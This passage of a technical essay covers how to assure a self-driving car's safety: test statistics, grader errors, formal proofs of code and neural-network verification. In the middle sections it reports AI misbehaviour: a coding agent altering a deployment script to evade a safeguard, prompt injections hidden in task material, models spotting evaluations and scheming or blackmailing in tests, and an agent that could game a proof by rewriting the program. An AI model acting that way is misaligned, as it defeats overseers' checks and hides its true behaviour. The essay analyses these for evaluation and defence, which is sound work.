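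independent ones. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.5 means that when the car fails one variant, it fails any other variant of the same scenario about half the time. The tester can then claim a failure rate of about one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000.

Strictly, this formula describes the precision of an estimated rate, but a direct argument gives almost the same answer for a series without failures. Suppose the car fails half the variants in certain bad scenarios and none in the rest. Testing twenty variants of a bad scenario is practically certain to produce a failure, so 1,500 scenarios without one show that at most 0.2% of scenarios are bad, and therefore that the car fails in at most 0.1% of emergencies. Extra variants add almost nothing. Even with an unlimited number, the 1,500 scenarios would be equivalent to only 3,000 independent tests, whereas doubling the number of scenarios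 would double that figure.

Driving on real roads has the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so a system that enters such a region may stay there for a while. One failure can also corrupt stored values and cause the next, and conditions can get steadily worse, as they do for an aircraft flying into a storm. If the record contains failures, an analyst can detect clustering by comparing how often one failure follows another with the overall failure rate. Without failures, the analyst can't make this comparison, so any doubt about independence has to come from knowledge of the system and its surroundings.

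If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in the system. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how confident an assessor could be that a classifier's failure rate was below 1%, under the most sceptical beliefs compatible with the assessor's evidence. Confidence kept rising with each success if the assessor was sure that the tests were independent, but otherwise it rose at first and then fell towards zero. It fell because an unreliable system would also produce a very long run of successes during a long stretch of easy conditions, such as weeks of dry daylight. This is a worst-case result and no reason to stop testing, and the decline starts later for an assessor who has less doubt. However, a tester gains more by seeking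 out different conditions than by extending the run. Restarting the system between tests also helps.

### Errors in the grading

Nobody can watch 30,000 simulations, so testers usually have a program decide which ones failed. Suppose the car's true failure rate is $10^{-4}$, and the grader misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of successes. The reported failure rate is then

$$r = 0.8 \times 10^{-4} + 0.001 \times (1 - 10^{-4}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-3}$$

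This is eleven times the true rate. Grader error accounts for 93% of it, so only two or three of about 32 flagged tests would be real failures.

A tester who knows the share of failures the grader catches, $s$, and the share of successes it wrongly flags, $f$, can solve for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.00108 - 0.001}{0.8 - 0.001} = 0.0001$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. It works well for common conditions but badly for rare ones, where it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If $f$ is 0.1% but the tester believes it is 0.09%, the corrected rate more than doubles. If the tester believes it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. To know $f$ to within a tenth of the car's failure rate, the tester would need to run the grader on about ten million tests known to have succeeded. Even if the tester knew $f$ exactly, 30,000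 tests would be too few. Chance alone would vary the number of flags by about six either way, giving an uncertainty of 2.4 failures in 10,000, more than twice the failure rate itself.

Having people review the 32 flagged tests takes much less work and removes most of the false flags, but it doesn't find any failures the grader missed. If the grader catches 80% of failures of every kind, the tester can compensate by running 37,500 tests instead of 30,000. But if it always misses one kind, such as a collision with someone lying in the road, no number of tests is enough. Testers can look for such gaps by planting known failures of many kinds and checking which ones the grader flags.

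OpenAI planted failures in this way to check the monitor that grades the severity of its coding agents' behaviour from 0 to 4. Apart from those planted cases, every alarm at level 4 has been false. In a replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above. A monitor that wrongly flagged one task in 1,600 would produce that many even if Astra never misbehaved. But some of the flags do look genuine, including one case where the model altered a deployment script to get around a safeguard.

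False braking is harder to grade than a missed pedestrian. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and the result depends on the simulation they use.

They also found that a record should distinguish wrong actions from missed actions, although the distinction doesn't change the bound if there have been no failures. In one of their examples, a classifier fails once after about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of error it made needs about $10^{13}$ further successes to regain the earlier confidence. One whose record doesn't specify the kind needs only about a thousandth as many, and so makes a more optimistic claim, even though both make the most cautious assumptions their evidence allows. This happens because the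 better-informed assessor can consider the possibility that a good classifier almost never makes this kind of error, which would make a single one strong evidence that the classifier isn't good.

### People who search for failures

The operational profile $Q$ describes how often situations arise when nobody is trying to cause a failure. An attacker replaces $Q$ with a different distribution. If they can find and reproduce a single input on which the system fails, they can present it every time, and the failure rate becomes 100%, whatever it was in ordinary use. For example, someone who discovers a poster that the detector always takes for a pedestrian could hang it over a busy road. The relevant measure is then the effort needed to find such an input, which we can hardly infer from the average failure rate in ordinary traffic.

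Testers can measure how much effort a successful attack takes by attacking the system themselves and recording how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that runs such attacks, hid harmful instructions in material that a language model would read while doing a task. OpenAI reports that within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 8.5% in 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and 45% in a hundred. The actual rate over a hundred attempts could be lower, because every attack may fail in some scenarios, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures. The figures also apply only to attackers about as skilled as Gray Swan's, and a new method of attack can suddenly make them obsolete.

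### Systems that can recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have passed the official test however many times it was repeated. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during road driving.

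Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to do so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. All 12 did clearly better than chance, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models recognise tests more often than they say so in their written reasoning.

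Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which the effect varies between models in both size and direction, including one that found at most small effects. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute does not know how far Astra's attacks on outside targets depended on the model working out that the targets were simulated. If Astra attacks only simulated targets, the 12% overstates the danger.

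Any such change in behaviour means that the failure rate in tests differs from the rate in use, and the tests sample only the former. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If recognising the test lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%. More tests would only make the estimate of the 5% more precise.

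Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that averaging realistic and artificial tests together doesn't solve this. Suppose one model always behaves well in tests and never in use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half the runs come from each setting, both models score 50%. Reporting the settings separately would reveal the difference, but the tester would need observations from real use, or tests that the model can't distinguish from it.

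OpenAI tries to build such tests by replaying real tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. When another model was shown pairs of records and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one a little under half the time. A rate of half would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still mentioned that it might be in a test more often in the replays than models had in the original work. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found low rates of misbehaviour, but it did not regard them as substantial evidence about the model because Astra made such remarks so often and the testing time was so short.

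Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's reasons for not publishing full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for extreme acts such as blackmail. The model's output often included remarks that it was in a test, and the set consisted of many similar variants of only three scenarios. Even without the remarks, if results from variants of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the whole set would be worth at most six independent tests.

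A pedestrian detector's test results can mislead in a similar way, even though the detector has no concept of a test. If its training images include many pictures of the standard test dummy, it may detect the dummy more reliably than it detects people. A developer can check this by comparing its miss rates for dummies and real pedestrians at the same distance and in the same light.

### The case for statistics

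Daniels and Tudor conclude in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that it is "fundamentally flawed" to model software as a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. One of their example programs has a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, after 65,535 successes. Another fails only on 29 February, so it could run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without failing, then fail the next day.

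Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the rules of the method, which require an analyst to define what counts as a trial and show that earlier trials can't affect it. If the program resets its memory before each run, the counter never overflows; otherwise the simple model doesn't apply. In the other example the date is an input, so a record that doesn't include 29 February can't support a claim about that day. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the omission "a textbook mistake", because the tester should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run. Both replies are correct, but a tester who hasn't thought of leap years is less likely to sample the right dates.

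Littlewood and Strigini think the model fits reactor protection well. Demands may come a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next, and the chance of failure stays roughly constant. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the Sizewell B software met its limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. Bishop (2020) says in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems, so the method "is not just abstract theory".

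An analyst can also estimate the errors in the profile, the correlation and the grading, and vary them to see how much the result changes. For example, an assessor who doubts that 40% of emergencies happen at night can recalculate the miss rate using 30%, which gives 1.18%, still too high. This method works less well for attackers and systems that recognise tests, because the tester can't sample attacks that nobody has invented yet or behaviour that appears only outside tests.

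Daniels and Tudor themselves rely on field data to argue that the aviation software standard DO-178 works. They say that in nearly 30 years of passenger service, no airliner has been lost because software developed under the standard failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is also a statistical argument, but without the numbers needed to judge its strength.

Field data also includes hazards that nobody thought to specify. Daniels and Tudor mention an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, in an accident that killed two people. As required, its software held back the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs registered weight, which delayed the braking. As with Leveson's chemical reactor, checking the program against its requirement would not have exposed the flaw.

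## Proving ordinary code correct

A proof doesn't depend on a sample of inputs, so an unrepresentative sample can't invalidate it. Proofs work best on ordinary code, in which a person or an AI system has spelled out every step. The braking car has plenty of this code between the detector and the brakes. One piece finds the nearest pedestrian and is short enough to prove correct by hand.

### A proof about a loop

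Suppose the detector has reported $n$ pedestrians and stored their distances in a list `d`, numbered from 0 to $n-1$. This code finds the smallest distance:

```
nearest = d[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if d[i] < nearest:
        nearest = d[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The precondition, which must be true before the code runs, is that the list contains at least one distance. The postcondition, which must be true afterwards, is that `nearest` is one of the distances and no larger than any of them.

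A loop can run any number of times, so an engineer can't check each pass separately. The engineer instead looks for an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that $i$ is at most $n$ and `nearest` is the smallest of the first $i$ distances. The proof then has three steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because $i$ is 1 and `nearest` is the first distance.
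2. Each pass keeps it true. If the next distance is smaller, the code copies it into `nearest`, and otherwise `nearest` was already the smallest. Either way, `nearest` is now the smallest of the first $i+1$ distances, and the code adds 1 to $i$.
3. When the loop stops, the postcondition follows. The loop stops only if $i$ is no longer below $n$, and the invariant doesn't let $i$ exceed $n$, so $i = n$ and `nearest` is the smallest of them all.

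The loop stops because $n - i$ falls by one on each pass. The argument holds for every $n$, whether the list has three distances or three million.

If the programmer had written `i <= n` by mistake, the last pass would read `d[n]`, which is just past the end of the list. Tests might still pass, because the value in memory there may happen to be larger than the right answer. But the proof would fail, because the engineer also has to show that every read stays inside the list, and $i \le n$ doesn't guarantee that.

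In a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq, every step has to follow a rule that is built into the checker or that someone has already proved. The rule for loops goes back to Tony Hoare in 1969. With $I$ for the invariant, $B$ for the loop's condition and $C$ for its body, it is

$$\frac{\{I \wedge B\}\; C\; \{I\}}{\{I\}\;\; \text{while } B \text{ do } C\;\; \{I \wedge \neg B\}}$$

Anyone who has proved the claim above the line may conclude the one below it. The checker only compares each step with its rule and rejects the proof if any step doesn't match. This is much easier than finding the invariant, so the checker can be a small program that people examine closely. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again.

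Finding invariants used to be skilled human work. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a paper about Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lists loop invariants among the annotations that users often have to supply and most developers have never learned to write.

The three steps above treat distances as ordinary numbers. Computers usually store them in a floating-point format, which includes a value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as 0/0. Every less-than comparison with NaN is false. If a sensor fault makes the first distance NaN, `nearest` therefore stays NaN to the end, and a later check that it is below 22.5 m is also false. The car would then ignore a pedestrian 10 m ahead who was second in the list. In a model with floating-point arithmetic, the proof fails at step 1 because NaN is not less than or equal to itself. The engineer could repair the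 proof by adding the precondition that every distance is a real number, but then the code that supplies the list has to guarantee this.

### seL4 and CompCert

For a long time, such proofs took so much work that they were limited to a few small and important programs. The best known is seL4, a microkernel, or operating-system core, that controls what every other program may access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published its proof in 2009. The kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

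Klein's team proved that the C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. The method resembles the loop proof, except that the invariant connects two programs. The memory of the C program must correspond to the state of the abstract one, and the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves this correspondence. Testing and student projects had already exposed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

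CompCert, which Xavier Leroy developed in France, addresses the first of those assumptions. It is a compiler that translates C into machine code, and Leroy proved that the machine code behaves as the C program allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. *Dafny* puts the proof at eight times the length of the compiler. The proof benefits every program compiled with CompCert, whereas the seL4 proof covers only seL4.

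### Proofs written by AI agents

In 2026 proofs became much easier to produce. Anthropic and the company Theorem proved properties of 123 libraries, starting from existing tests called fuzz harnesses. These are small programs, maintained by many open-source projects, that pass a fuzzer's random bytes to a library. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turned 239 of them into theorems. Its software compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with an openly published instruction set. It then combined the program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the theorem that the program never crashes, so nobody had to write a specification by hand. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's checker accepted or rejected it.

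The theorem covers every input below 64 MB. For each one, the program must finish normally, without an illegal memory access or a failed internal check, however the modelled operating system responds.

The attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only if the input is tens of megabytes long. Fuzzers rarely find those because they favour short inputs that run quickly. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

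Comparing this with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the gain, because most of the new theorems are much weaker. They show that a program never crashes, but it could still give wrong answers, whereas the seL4 proof establishes what the kernel does. Some harnesses contain stronger checks, such as that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. The project also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows its published standard.

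A harness also uses a library in one particular way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a library they constructed, which reads data in pieces. A program opens 64 bytes and requests 40, then another 40. The library should return only the remaining 24 bytes, but it compares each request with the total length instead of with what is left, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once after opening the data, so the theorem about it is true even though the library is faulty. A proof that repeated reads are safe would need the invariant that the reading position never passes the end, which this library violates.

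In 29 of the real libraries, the harnesses called 22.1% of the available functions on average. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write new harnesses that make calls in any permitted order, and these reached 89.3%. Nobody has yet proved the new theorems, which are harder because the sequence of calls can be arbitrarily long. Lim and colleagues published the new harnesses as a challenge, and ordinary testing with them has already exposed new bugs.

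The proofs also apply to the RISC-V program that the project compiled with extra error checks. Most computers run a different build of the same library on a different type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. Like the RISC-V proofs, it is about the machine code itself, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base for that program.

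### The Signal proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code aimed to prove stronger properties of a single program. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced that AlphaProof Code's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging protocol down to machine instructions. Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove and had to review only about 1% of the code. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof's length at more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts it at about 6.5 million.

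The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, because a prover can fail to find a proof even when the code is secure.

As with the 123 libraries, the proof covers only part of the software. EconoTimes reports that the verified program was a harness for conversations between two people and left out much of libsignal, the library behind the app. The proof also assumes perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. If someone broke one of the underlying ciphers, the proof would still be valid in its model, but other people could read the messages.

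### Bugs in verified software

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but takes little confidence from the claim that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things. The bugs that researchers have found in verified systems, most of them in the trusted base, support this caution.

Bugs in verified systems are often in the unproved code next to the proved code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified and unverified parts met, and none in the protocols that the proofs covered. In Verdi, for example, the code that packed requests into messages let a client insert extra commands, and a server that crashed while updating its saved data could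 lose that data. Another bug was in the verification tools, where IronFleet's build program could report success when the prover had crashed.

CompCert's problems were partly in its model of the machine. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues published a study comparing how different compilers translated randomly generated C programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including a few in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. In one case, CompCert produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because its model of the processor didn't include that limit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error. After CompCert's developers fixed the bugs the study had found, six years of processor time spent on testing found no other program that it translated wrongly. The other compilers all translated some programs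 wrongly because of errors in their optimising stages, which are proved correct in CompCert.

The gap in SP1 Hypercube's verification was in the theorem. SP1 is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a certificate that others can check to confirm that the program ran correctly. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, and the security company Nethermind announced Lean proofs for 62 RISC-V instructions. Gunton (2026) reports in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that SP1 failed two of 64 tests in a standard suite. One test was for an instruction that SP1 had never supported, and the other was for JALR, which the announcement listed as verified.

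The JALR instruction makes a program jump to an address. The processor computes the address by adding two numbers and setting the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so if the sum is 1001, the program should jump to 1000. SP1 left out the last step and rejected 1001 because it isn't divisible by four. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was divisible by four, so it didn't apply to this case. A comment in the code marked that assumption as something to prove later. The theorems also showed only that SP1 accepts no incorrect step, not that it accepts every correct one, so they didn't rule out SP1 refusing a valid jump. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, because compilers almost never produce such jumps.

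Anyone who knows the notation can find preconditions like this by reading the theorem. Axioms need the same attention, because Lean accepts them without proof and a single false one would make every statement provable. The SP1 proofs added four axioms. Two of them state that a certain memory check always succeeds. Gunton considers this true, but the developers had to assume it because proving it exceeded Lean's computing limit.

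A compiler bug can undermine a system like SP1 even if every instruction is right. The certificate covers the machine code, so if the compiler mistranslated the source, the certificate confirms that the wrong program ran correctly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) investigates this threat with an AI agent. The agent takes known bugs in LLVM, the compiler software Rust relies on, and tries to write a valid Rust program that triggers each one.

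### Testing what a proof assumes

Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit that tests the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of their 16 bugs automatically. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed the program to test whether its C code, translated by a real compiler and running in real memory, behaved as the proof's model predicted. In two hours, they fed it about 64 million altered proofs without a crash, a hang or a memory error. The same fuzzing found five of the bugs they list in an earlier checker for the same job.

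Tests are also the usual way to check a model of software that has no exact definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. A second agent has accepted 4,071 of the copies, and the work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the copies, so the agents checked that a copy matched the original by comparing the two on tens of thousands of inputs. If 30,000 independent inputs produce no mismatch, then under the zero-failure bound the copy could still differ from the original on up to one in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. The theorem also covers the most unusual inputs, but the evidence that it applies to real Python is weaker for those inputs.

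In the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that on more than 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter gave the same result as CPython in 99.95% of cases. The remaining mismatches, about 850, were all in known special cases. The proof couldn't have revealed them because it compared the interpreter with the description, not with CPython.

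### The ordinary code in an AI system

A neural network is usually a small part of the program that uses it. In the braking car, ordinary code reads the camera, runs the network, finds the nearest pedestrian and sends the brake command. Errors in this code count towards the same limits as the detector's. The limit for false braking is one in 20,000 hours, so if the ordinary code caused one in 40,000 hours, only half the allowance would remain for the detector. A proof that this code requests hard braking only when the detector reports a pedestrian would leave the detector all but a small share of the allowance, which would be kept for errors in the trusted base.

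The must-brake requirement has a deadline of half a second, so the model must describe how long each instruction takes as well as what it does. Without timing, a proof can show that the brake command is eventually sent, but not that it is sent on time. OpenNET lists things that the 123-library proofs don't cover, including threads (which let a program do several things at once), hardware faults, and libraries loaded while a program runs. A car's software is likely to involve all three.

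Proof has also become more useful because AI now writes so much of this code. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer such proven code to handwritten code. This is reasonable if people control the theorem, because an agent that can change both the program and the theorem may find it easier to change the theorem than to fix the program.

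The Anthropic project had to guard against this because Claude could patch a library when it found a bug, and could have made a theorem easy to prove by rewriting the program to do almost nothing. Lim and colleagues explain that the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and recorded every patch for audit. A fixed procedure generated the theorem from the harness and the compiled program, so Claude couldn't weaken it directly.

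Developers can benefit from formal methods without a complete proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude translate a toolkit for building AI agents into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that it doesn't prove the toolkit correct, because the model also chose what to formalise and which assumptions to make.

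## Proving properties of a neural network

A typical image network puts every image through the same fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons, so it has no loops that need an invariant. Proofs about it are hard because the comparisons create so many cases.

Verifiers for networks all answer the same kind of question. Given a network $f$, a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, is it true that

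$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for all } x \in X\,?$$

For local robustness, $X$ contains every image close to a recorded one, and $Y$ contains the outputs that give the same label. A verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

In many networks each neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A very small example has two such neurons:

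$$y = \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,\; 0 \le b \le 1$$

At least one of the two terms is always 0, and the other is the difference between $a$ and $b$, so $y$ is never above 1. How could a program prove this bound?

Bound propagation carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. Since $a$ and $b$ are between 0 and 1, $a-b$ is between $-1$ and 1, and $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ is between 0 and 1. The same is true of $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, so $y \le 2$. This bound is correct but loose. For $y$ to reach 2, $a-b$ and $b-a$ would both have to equal 1, which is impossible, but the method treats the two neurons' ranges as independent even though the neurons share their inputs. In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer, often until the final bound is useless.

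Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. If $a \ge b$, the second neuron is 0 and $y = a-b \le 1$. If $a \le b$, the first neuron is 0 and $y = b-a \le 1$. The two cases cover every input, so $y \le 1$. Once enough splits have fixed which neurons are on and off, the network is a linear function in each case, and its maximum is easy to compute.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. For $z$ between $-1$ and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Using that line for both neurons gives

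$$y \le \frac{a-b+1}{2} + \frac{b-a+1}{2} = 1$$

because $a$ and $b$ cancel. Lines are loose too (at $z=0$ the line is at 0.5 and ReLU is at 0), so in larger networks they rarely settle everything. The best current tools compute linear bounds on a graphics processor, split on a neuron where the result is still too loose, and compute the bounds again.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

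If $n$ neurons can each be on or off, splitting can produce $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. A cleverer method might avoid most of them, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of networks is NP-complete. A fast method for all such problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check, and nobody knows one. Here "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

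The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The number of conditions that hold in this clause is then $s = x_1 + (1-x_2) + x_3$. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(1-s)$ outputs 0 if at least one condition holds and 1 if none does. With one such neuron for each clause $j$, the output

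$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j \text{ReLU}(1-s_j)$$

reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. An input of 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so a second output excludes it:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \big(x_i - \text{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big)$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, $y_2$ is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no such inputs give $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, so a fast verifier would also solve the puzzle quickly.

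*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that reachability is hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons and simple specifications. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in an earlier proof. A counterexample is fast to check only if its numbers are short enough to write down, so the proof must show that whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too.

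NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verifiers. The contest included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved the problems for all 100 networks.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

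Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with perhaps 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Katz's team verified an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the relative position, courses and speeds of two aircraft, and selects one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn.

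Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve a set of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the value before ReLU and one for the value after. At first it allows the two values to be inconsistent with ReLU. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has to. They found that the program could ignore many neurons altogether.

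Researchers have proved, for example, that a collision-avoidance network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and that a network never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Each proof covers infinitely many situations, and a pilot would understand all of them because the inputs are physical quantities.

The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

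### The 2026 competition

The main part of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Its 2026 results varied greatly between kinds of network:

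| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Right advisory for a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
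| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A larger network is not always harder to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every query about it. Some of those queries let only one pixel change, which leaves most neurons fixed. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

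The people who proposed the queries had removed many easy images and, for the transformers, also images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so these fractions don't describe ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues give a better indication, with results on 10,000 test images for each of six networks that their developer had trained to make proofs easier. One network labelled 83.5% of small photographs in ten classes correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the label was correct and the verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel could alter it. When changes of up to 8/255 were allowed, the figures for a network trained for them were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these photographs correctly, so provably robust networks are currently much less accurate. By comparison, the braking car's detector may miss at most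 one emergency in 100.

The competition also included a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove was that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the object after small pixel changes. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries. Object detection is closer to pedestrian detection than classification is. But the brakes also depend on where the box is, and the property allows the box to be in the wrong place.

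### Trusting the verifier

Most network verifiers report that a property holds without producing a proof that a separate checker could confirm, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the whole verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs.

For now they rely on disagreements between tools to find wrong proofs. If one tool reports a proof and another supplies a valid counterexample, the proof was wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, mainly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

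A wrong proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties held, although α,β-CROWN, the next best, could prove only 123. ACT may be right, but the proposers of this set had removed the images with easily found counterexamples. They warn that the remaining queries may not expose a faulty verifier. To catch such verifiers, another set of queries contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN's one error was in that set.

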